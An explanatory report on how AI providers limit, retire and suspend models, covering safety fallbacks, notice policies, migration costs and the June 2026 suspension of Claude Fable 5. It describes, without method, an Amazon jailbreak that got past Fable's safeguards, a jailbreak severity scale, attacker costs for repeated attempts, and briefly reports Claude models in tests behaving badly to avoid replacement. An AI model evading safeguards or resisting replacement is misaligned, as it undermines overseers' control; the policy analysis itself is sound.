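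Visible fallbacks also complicate testing, but testers can account for them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting Fable's refusals as failures lowered its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled alone, 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. Evaluators could separate these results because they knew when the fallback had happened. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software now records which model produced each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

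The first GPQA figure better shows what the model can do, and the second better shows what a customer would have got from Fable without a fallback. A developer choosing a model for a chemistry product needs both figures and the fallback model's score.

A hidden limit also makes the customer pay full price for a weakened answer. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and $50 per million output tokens, and the original policy mentioned no discount. With a visible fallback, the customer pays the fallback model's rates for its answer.

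Developers may also have to pay for refusals. Anthropic charges for the input when it refuses a request about biology, frontier model development or the model's internal reasoning, even if the model has written nothing. A request with 100,000 input tokens would cost $1 at Fable's standard rate, and the developer would pay again for the fallback. Anthropic does not charge for a cybersecurity refusal that comes before any output. It says it bills only in categories where it finds few false positives, and that the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

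The deterrent is weak for short prompts. At Fable's rate, an attacker could make 10,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens each for $200. With long conversations of 100,000 tokens, the same number of attempts would cost $10,000, though caching repeated text could reduce this.

Caching creates a further cost for honest developers. Anthropic can store the start of a long conversation so that the developer doesn't pay full price to process it on every turn, but each model needs its own stored copy. A fallback model must store the conversation again, which costs more than reading an existing copy. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for the difference. Developers who build their own retry have to claim the refund by sending back a code included in the refusal.

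### Limits that save computing capacity

Providers also restrict how much customers can use a model, whatever they use it for. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in its subscription plans only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits. Anthropic said in advance that it was setting this limit because it expected demand to be high and difficult to predict, and that it would return Fable to the plans when it had enough capacity. API customers, who pay for each token, had full access from the start.

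The suspension of Fable 5 on 12 June interrupted this plan. When the model came back on 1 July, Anthropic let most subscribers use up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July, after which they needed paid credits. It announced these terms on 30 June, giving subscribers about a week's notice of the change. A developer who used Fable through a subscription to write code might have to change models mid-project, while a product that called the API could continue as before.

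OpenAI made a similar division when it removed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers but kept GPT-5.3-Codex available through the API. In the thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, one subscriber called this a "pricing rug pull" because they had found GPT-5.3-Codex more reliable than its successors and it had used fewer tokens. Another user reported spending about $10 in two hours after moving to GPT-5.5 through the API. A third complained that a logo change across 16 files had used 11% of a five-hour allowance. These complaints may not be typical, but they show how a model can become too expensive for someone without being withdrawn.

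Providers can also limit the length of an answer. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported in *Opus 4.6 output just got capped to 64k since last night* that Claude Opus 4.6 had begun failing at tasks it used to complete. The model could produce 128,000 tokens in one answer, but the tool appeared to stop it at around 64,000. The model then retried with shorter versions until one fitted. If the user was right, Google had halved the limit without telling customers, who had to work out the cause from failed tasks.

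One way to distinguish a capacity limit from a safety limit is to ask whether a customer can pay to remove it. After 7 July, anyone with enough credits, including a criminal using a stolen credit card, could use Fable 5 as much as before. Customers need approval to have the cybersecurity classifiers removed, and paying more is not enough. A capacity limit can make an attack slower or more expensive, but this side effect will disappear when the provider buys more computers.

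According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, Anthropic has restricted its coding tool to stop people from copying games, and users report that Opus 5.5 also blocks reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). This could also block developers trying to recover the design of their own old software.

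## Retiring a model with notice

Providers also save computing capacity by shutting down old models. OpenAI's documentation lists 34 models or groups of model versions with shutdown dates between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the speech-recognition model Whisper. In an ordinary retirement, the provider announces a shutdown date, recommends a replacement and keeps the old model running until that date. Developers have to use that time to test whether their products still work with the replacement.

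### Fixed names and moving names

Some model names that developers put in their requests refer to one fixed version and usually end in a date, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. Developers call using such a name "pinning". Other names, called aliases, refer to whichever version the provider currently assigns to them. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so a product that used the alias changed models twice that year without anyone editing its code.

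Pinning protects a developer from such changes only while the pinned version exists. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether the undated name gpt-5-mini would keep working after the dated version shut down. OpenAI's documentation now gives both names the same shutdown date, 11 December 2026. A provider can also redirect a dated name to a different version, as Google did in May 2025 when it pointed gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a newer version of the model.

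Microsoft, which resells models from OpenAI and others through its Foundry service, lets most customers choose when to switch versions. They can switch as soon as Microsoft changes the default, switch only when the old version retires, or turn off automatic switching, in which case their product stops working on the retirement date. Customers who reserve computing capacity must switch by hand.

### From the announcement to the last request

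Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the usual way. On 30 September 2026 it announced the retirement and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Developers could export their firm's usage by API key to find the programs that still called the old model. On 30 November Anthropic shut the model down on its own API, and requests to it began to return a 404 error. Amazon Bedrock customers can use Sonnet 4.5 until 8 April 2027, because Amazon sets its own dates.

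Google often keeps an old model's name working and changes the model behind it. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it for general use, and began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. There is no earlier warning in Google's log.

Google gave more notice for two older models. In September it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, but said they were "not deprecated" and would run "until further notice". Six weeks later it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects companies' announcements, Google began sending 2.5 Pro requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December and charging the newer model's price for them.

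Rerouting prevents a "not found" error, but a request written for the old model may still fail. For example, some developers write the start of the model's answer themselves, perhaps an opening bracket, so the model continues in the format their software expects. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* says the newer model does not support this technique and that developers must remove it when they upgrade.

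Resellers also reroute requests. A customer of the hosting company Vercel suspected from test results that requests for Gemini 3 Pro were going to another model, and asked about it in a forum thread called *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*. Vercel replied that many customers relied on the retired model, so it had sent their requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same price to keep their apps running. When a model is switched without notice, a developer may find out only from a larger bill or a customer's complaint, whereas failed requests would reveal a problem at once.

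### How much notice the companies promise

The five companies measure notice differently. OpenAI and Anthropic count from the announcement to the shutdown. Microsoft sets a retirement date when it launches a model and sends a reminder as the date approaches. Google announces a date only after it has released the next stable version. The table gives each company's policy, with Microsoft's and Google Cloud's as of May 2026.

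| Company | Generally available models | Previews and variants | Stated exceptions | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | 3 months for specialised variants and image models; possibly 2 weeks for previews | Safety or compliance | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | No separate period | None stated | 404 error |
| Google | No fixed number of days | No fixed number of days | None stated | 404 error, or rerouting to a newer model |
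| Microsoft | Usually 18 months from launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before the end | At least 30 days | Security or compliance | Automatic upgrade, or 410 error ("gone") |
| Amazon | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Stated for each model | Some models follow the original provider's terms | Requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement |

OpenAI promises the longest notice of the model makers, but it has not always given it. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller versions of both, instead of the six months it had promised. In the same month it gave six months' notice for GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised variant for which its policy requires only three.

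According to its published dates, Anthropic has met its 60-day minimum notice period in all eleven retirement announcements since September 2024. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, but only 60 to 62 days in its six most recent announcements. A developer who planned around six months would now have about a third of that time.

Google's notice periods vary the most. It gave 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 15 for the stable versions of its video model Veo 3, and 11 for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. On 1 December it gave two weeks' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, which it had presented in October as its most capable model. Requests for Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon at the same price per token, but Google warns that Carbon may use more tokens and take longer on complex tasks.

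Microsoft's fixed dates are easier to plan around, but the company names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before the old model retires. It argues that choosing earlier could send customers to a model that is no longer the best one available. Its labels are also inconsistent. In Microsoft's documentation, a "deprecated" model still works for existing customers, but the API calls that stage "Deprecating" and uses "Deprecated" for a model that has already retired. A program that treated the API's "Deprecated" label as advance notice would therefore warn developers only after the model had shut down.

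Amazon customers can lose access to a model before its retirement date. AWS warns that once it has scheduled a model's retirement, existing customers may lose access if they go 15 days without using it. A firm that uses the model only for a monthly sales report could be cut off between two reports, months before the notice period ends.

For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS promises six months' notice in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, but providers can raise the price after three months. Barking Iguana, a programming blog, reports that the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled in this later period, to $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The AWS page also lists some much shorter notice periods. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was marked for retirement in Mumbai and London on 10 October 2026, with an end date of 13 November, 34 days later. Customers there may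 have been warned earlier in some other way.

These notice periods don't help a developer who misses the announcement. Anthropic emails customers who are actively using a model on Anthropic's own API, but tells users of cloud platforms not to rely on an email. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a poster complained that an email had announced a shutdown of speech models that wasn't listed on the company's deprecations page. OpenAI now provides shutdown dates through its API, so a firm's software can check for retirements every day.

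### Why a new model may not fit an old product

A replacement model may accept the same requests as the old one and still answer them differently, because the API specifies the form of a request but not what the model will write. Developers adjust their products to the old model's behavior by trial and error, often without recording what they changed.

The five-person firm that sells a program for drafting sales emails may have a prompt that says "keep it short". The old model responded with 80 words, and the new one writes 200. The firm's software uses the first line as the subject, but the new model puts a friendly remark there. The firm had also tested whether customers could trick the old model into promising discounts. It can infer little about the new model from those results, so it has to repeat the tests. Its salespeople have learned which instructions produce a good draft, and some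 of those no longer work.

Users can also be attached to details that a benchmark would not measure. In thread titles on OpenAI's forum, users have pleaded to keep two speech models because "familiar voices matter" and worried that retiring an image model would spoil the look of a game. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it because some subscribers needed more time and preferred its manner, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it retired the model again.

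The best-known measurement of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which a person would ignore but which made the code fail when software ran it directly, so the drop does not mean the model became that much worse at programming. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the steps when asked to.

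The study covers models from 2023, so its percentages don't apply to a migration in 2026. But the programming result shows that a minor change in format can break a product even when the model's ability stays the same or improves.

Developers have recently reported similar trouble, though with less careful measurement. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer wrote that a retired preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had been the only model to do a certain task reliably. The developer cited thousands of logs and said that Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90% of the time on that task, and that Gemini 3.1 was too slow and expensive for the app. The developer did not publish the logs, and Gemini 3 Flash may have needed a different prompt.

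Some settings disappear along with the model. Developers have long used temperature to control how much a model's answers vary, setting it to zero to get the same answer as often as possible. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the October 2026 version of its API, which now returns an error when a request includes them. Google deprecated the same three settings in July. A firm that used a temperature of zero to sort invoices consistently now has to try to get that consistency through the prompt.

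OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of a model on the same day as the model itself. It will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, but its self-service customers can start new fine-tuning jobs only until 6 January. A customer that has not trained a replacement by then will have to get the same results by prompting, or train a model elsewhere. Microsoft will run its customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until October 2027.

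### An illustrative migration budget

The amount of testing needed to check a replacement model depends mostly on how many prompts a product contains. Suppose a firm has 30 prompts, each with 200 test cases. It runs each case five times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and it tests both models so that it can compare their results. That makes 60,000 runs. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is typical of a careful migration.

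| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 30 prompts × 200 cases × 5 runs × 2 models | 60,000 |
| Tokens | 60,000 calls × 2,000 tokens | 120 million |
| Model charges | 120 million tokens at $5 per million | $600 |
| Repairs | 30 prompts × 6 hours | 180 hours |
| Labour cost | 180 hours at $100 an hour | $18,000 |

Labour costs 30 times as much as the model calls, so free test credits from the provider would save the firm only about 3% of the total. The budget also leaves out writing the 6,000 test cases, which a firm that had never tested its prompts systematically would have to do first.

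If one engineer can spend half of a 40-hour week on the migration, the repairs take nine weeks, or 63 days. OpenAI's six months would leave ample time. Anthropic's 60 days would be three days too short even if the engineer started on the day of the announcement, and Google's two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon would require 90 hours of work a week.

Half of the calls go to the old model, so the firm must make them before the shutdown. Afterwards it can test whether the new model's answers are acceptable, but not whether they differ from the old model's. Kim estimates that 82% of moves off retired models came after the shutdown date, which suggests that many developers can't make this comparison unless they saved the old model's answers.

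An overall score can also stay the same when some cases get worse. If the old and new models each pass 190 of the 200 cases for a prompt, their scores are identical, but the new model's ten failures may all be cases that the old model handled correctly. Customers who relied on those cases would see the product get worse, so the firm has to compare the results case by case.

Microsoft also recommends sending a small share of live traffic to the new model before moving the rest, because tests made in advance can miss problems that appear in real use (migration guidance, as summarised by baeke.info, 2026). In Microsoft's worked example, the customer ends up running two models, each for the work it does better. That may suit a large company, but a small one would then have two retirement dates to track.

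### What a customer can demand

The developer in the example has paid $18,000 to keep a product working as it did before. The notice policy does not require the provider to share that cost, and none of the five companies' policies offers compensation for migration work.

The policies also let the provider act sooner. OpenAI's minimum periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and OpenAI judges whether they do. Microsoft "reserves the right to invoke an emergency retirement with shortened notice" and refers customers to the Azure terms of service for details. For Gemini products on its cloud, such as its coding assistant, Google sets the notice period in the "Discontinuation of Services" section of its terms. That section covers only the features and services it lists.

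A promise in a contract is generally easier to enforce than one on a documentation page, which the provider can edit. But a small customer might recover little even if the provider breaches the contract, because cloud contracts commonly limit the provider's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a firm that spent $5,000 on model calls could recover at most $5,000 of its $18,000 loss, and a lawsuit would probably cost more than that. Its practical remedy is to switch providers, which requires the same migration work.

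Large customers can sometimes keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI may sell them dedicated computing capacity to run it on, and Amazon allows a customer to make a private arrangement with the model's provider. Microsoft does not grant extensions, according to its documentation.

Providers occasionally extend a retirement date for all customers. On 14 September 2026, Google moved the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 2 October to 15 March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The extension came 18 days before the original deadline, too late to help developers who had already migrated. If providers often did this, customers would have a reason to delay migrating, and those who delayed would be unprepared whenever a provider kept to its date.

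### The Codex withdrawal and research that cannot be repeated

Researchers have a different problem from companies, because a better model can't replace the one they studied. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, a family of code-writing models that predates its coding tool of the same name, that access would end on 23 March. Killed by OpenAI, an unofficial list of the company's discontinued products, also lists the notice as three days. Codex was a free test version with no paying customers, but scientists had come to depend on it.

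Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, some to study reasoning rather than programming. Anyone who wanted to repeat their experiments had three days to do it. After complaints, OpenAI said it would keep Codex available to researchers who applied through its access programme, but everyone else still lost it.

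The reversal helped with future experiments, but an application process is a poor basis for checking published work. The provider decides who may check the results, including any that might be unflattering to its model, and it can end the programme later. Still, OpenAI's quick change of course suggests that it could afford to serve a small group of researchers and had not considered them when it set the retirement date.

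Losing an old model also makes new research harder to interpret. Suppose Codex solves 40% of a set of problems in a 2023 paper, and in 2026 another team solves 90% with a new prompting method on a current model. Without Codex, the team cannot test how much of the gain comes from its method and how much from the newer model. It could run the old method on the current model, but if that already solves 88% of the problems, the new method has little room to improve the score.

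Saved answers solve part of this problem. If the first team published every prompt and response, others could check its scoring, though they could not ask the model anything new. Few research groups keep such records for outsiders, and in October 2026 someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived answers and test results from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo released in June 2023.

No one seems to have counted how many published studies depend on retired models. The figure of about a hundred covers only Codex, and only up to March 2023. The total must be far larger, since researchers have also published many studies on GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and the first Gemini models.

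### Longer notice and preserved models

Longer notice would help both developers and researchers, but someone has to pay to keep the old model running. Amazon's extended access lets the provider raise the price in the last months, so the customers who stay bear the cost. This seems fairer than charging all customers for a model that only a few still use. It also shows how much those few value the old model, since a firm facing an $18,000 migration may be willing to pay double for three months while it finishes the work. Researchers with small budgets would be less able to pay, so they would need an exemption or a grant.

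In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that when it retires models, users have to migrate and researchers lose access to models they are studying or comparing. It also mentions risks to the models' welfare and to safety, because a model may behave badly to avoid being replaced, as Claude models have done in some of Anthropic's tests.

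Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with running them. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a cloud company will store for less than $100 a month. To answer even one question, the provider has to load those two terabytes into the memory of a group of expensive AI chips, which then cannot serve a newer model. Preserving a model therefore makes it possible to restore access later, but doesn't give developers access now. Anthropic "hopes to make past models publicly available again" but has set no date.

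A provider could keep a retired model partly available by running it for, say, one week every three months and letting researchers queue their experiments. The model would then occupy its chips for about 8% of the year. The provider would also need to keep the old software and settings, because the same weights can produce different answers under a different system prompt or safety filter.

Publishing the weights would give researchers permanent access at no further cost to the provider. A user asked for this in a thread on OpenAI's forum before the company shut down its video model, Sora 2. A provider cannot remove an open-weight model from researchers' own computers, so such a model is a safer choice for work that others may want to repeat. But the provider would give up control over what people do with the model. This may matter little for an old model that is weaker than those already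 available for download. If the provider retired the model because it was dangerous, publishing the weights would undo the withdrawal.

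## Withdrawing a model at once: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic normally gives developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In June 2026 it shut down Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, within five hours of receiving a US government order, and kept it offline for 18 days. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model.

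### From the order to the return of access

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for use in defence.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The order didn't cover American citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone and kept its other models running.

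Even for a small customer, citizenship would have been hard to check. Anthropic could not have learned from the API key of the five-person firm that sells an email-drafting program whether the firm's engineers, or the salespeople who use the program, were US citizens. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough either, because the order also covered foreign citizens in the United States, such as a French citizen working in Texas.

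Willison, the blogger who had objected to Fable's hidden limits, timed the shutdown with a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. Fable was still answering at 9:57 pm Eastern time. A minute later the script received a message recommending Opus 4.8, along with a 404 error, as it would for a retired model.

| Date | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected Glasswing partners |
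| 12 June | Shut down for everyone | Shut down for everyone |
| 26 June | Still shut down | Government approves access for some US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back on Anthropic's own services | Access restored |

Mythos came back first, although it was the less restricted model. On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could enforce the revised restriction because it knew which organisations used Mythos and no longer had to know each employee's nationality. Fable had far too many users for a similar list of trusted partners.

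Customers of Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft waited longer for Fable to return than Anthropic's direct customers did. Anthropic promised only that it would restore the model on those services "as quickly as possible".

### The disputed jailbreak

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

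Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, a severe enough jailbreak of Fable would give the public access to Mythos. Anthropic argued that this jailbreak fell far short of that, giving access only to routine defensive work that Fable's classifiers block as a precaution.

To support this, Anthropic tried the tasks in the Amazon report on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the single exploit, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anyone who lost access to Fable on 12 June could therefore have done these tasks with another model that evening.

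This is good evidence that the reported results were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was. A task that Haiku can do is too easy to show how much of Mythos's ability the jailbreak exposed. The government may have worried about what a skilled attacker could get from the same method on a harder target. To find out, someone would have to try the method on tasks that only Mythos could do. Anthropic maintains that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it has not published such a test.

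Accounts of the findings also differ. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and did not mention the exploit code it described on 30 June. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, wrote that the concern was access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a reader of the underlying work who considered it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak".

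Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. If this was the real reason, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was irrelevant, because Haiku's success at one exploit has no bearing on whether China could copy Mythos. The outcome fits the jailbreak explanation better, since the fix Anthropic announced was a new classifier for the reported method.

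That classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also wrongly flags more ordinary coding and debugging requests, so the restored model is slightly less useful to developers than the original.

Anthropic also reported that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so if this report is accurate, the department's own experts may not have supported the shutdown. But Anthropic is the only source for the testers' opinion, and a safeguard that is strong in general can still have one serious gap.

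### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic had told users at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies could release almost no new models. There was no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from one that justified a shutdown, so on 30 June Anthropic proposed a scale with four criteria for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

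| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It would greatly speed up even an expert's work |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same method works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and online |

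Anthropic's proposal did not explain how to combine the scores, and the choice of method could change the result. Suppose an assessor scores each criterion from one to three. One jailbreak is easy to use and widely shared online, but unlocks a single task that any model can do, so it scores 1, 1, 3 and 3. Another unlocks a wide range of expert-level attacks but takes a specialist weeks to reproduce, so it scores 3, 3, 1 and 1. Both total eight, though a power company would fear the second far more. A useful scale would have to give capability gain more weight than the other criteria.

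Capability gain also depends on what other models can do, so the same jailbreak would score lower each time a competitor released a stronger model. This makes sense when deciding whether shutting down one model would help, since an attacker could use the competitor's model instead. But if every company applied this standard, each could cite the others as a reason to keep its own model running while the danger from all of them grew.

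Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary safeguards against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it confirmed their severity. It was also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock and a programme through which outside researchers could submit jailbreaks. It did not say at what score it would withdraw a model, or at what score a government should order it to do so.

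### The legal basis

Export controls usually require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on one company privately, through an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the department has often used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic took the same form but covered nearly everyone who was not American.

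Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

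Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But a rule about China and Russia does not easily justify cutting off Canadians, so the order's worldwide reach presumably had to rest on the ground for emerging technologies.

That ground has its own difficulty, because the Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint for a missile engine qualifies because someone needs it to build the engine. Commerce did not identify any item that people need Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use. Its earlier AI rules had covered a model's weights, and Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time it had treated the model itself as a controlled technology.

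The Commerce Department also treated access through an API as an export. When a developer in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on a computer that Anthropic or its cloud partner controls, and only text goes to Canada. The department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since. Members of Congress had proposed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power.

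Not every lawyer thought the order was illegal. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written for the legal site Lawfare three days after the shutdown, Alan Rozenshtein considered the legal authority for the order plausible and the facts murky. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his article as a warning that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it.

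Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a start-up in San Jose, makes software that drafts court documents, and some of its employees are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

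Legion also had to show that Commerce had acted outside its powers altogether, because the Act exempts decisions made under it from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Fable returned on 1 July, so Legion had no shutdown left to overturn, and whether remote access counts as an export remained unresolved.

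### What the shutdown cost developers

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* pointed out that Fable had been public for just over three days, very little time for a company to become dependent on a model.

As a rough estimate based on its migration budget, the firm with 30 prompts could move four of them in three days if each took six hours to adapt and one engineer worked full time. The other 26 would still be running on an older model, and the firm could switch the four back by restoring the previous version of its code. A company that used Fable only to help write its own software could change models in a menu.

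Legion also claimed that competitive ground lost during the suspension could never be regained. This is more plausible, since a few weeks can matter to a start-up. But competitors that used Fable lost access the same evening, so Legion risked falling behind only those using other providers' best models.

TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reported that Anthropic had restored Fable with nationality checks and that Legion's Canadian developers remained cut off. Anthropic's timeline doesn't include a restoration with nationality checks, and Fable was still offline for everyone when Legion sued. But a shutdown that applied only to foreigners would have left Legion, an American company, with Canadian staff who couldn't use the same tools as their colleagues.

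Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A bank could add a nationality check to the identity checks it already makes. The five-person firm would have to ask every salesperson using its program for proof of citizenship, and many would refuse to show a passport to get help with an email.

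The same order would have done more damage six months later. By then the 30-prompt firm might have moved everything to Fable and stopped maintaining its old prompts. An engineer working half-time on repairs during the 12 weekdays of the shutdown would have fixed eight prompts before Fable returned, leaving the other 22 broken unless the firm had a tested fallback. The order came early enough to spare most developers, so it did little to test O'Brien and colleagues' worry about shutting down a model that many products depend on.

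IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* quotes critics who complained that the order had taken the best models away from security teams. Some allied governments had already been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models for two weeks, while the company was trying to improve the safeguards.

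Some of the harm may outlast the suspension. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, warned that every unpredictable interruption pushes developers and governments toward Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Théodore Christakis, a law professor, urged Europeans not to see the order as a deliberate weapon against them. He thought it might reflect a legitimate security concern, though he allowed in *The Anthropic episode* that it might equally have been misguided, and in either case a hospital in Lyon would have lost the model.

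### Who can order a withdrawal now

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, a month after Fable's return. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

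The Act lays out steps the Commission can take first. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider may offer to fix the problem. The Commission can make such an offer binding and close the case. These steps would be difficult to complete in one evening, but they give a provider more chance to respond than Anthropic had on 12 June.

In the United States, the source of this power is harder to identify. On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework under which the government would test leading models up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and did not release it widely until the administration agreed in July.

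*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. No law obliged OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

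The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to people quoted in the Wall Street Journal, it covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts open-weight models made by US companies. The companies and the White House may disagree about which models qualify (Ramkumar (2026), *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for open-weight models, which nobody can recall afterwards.

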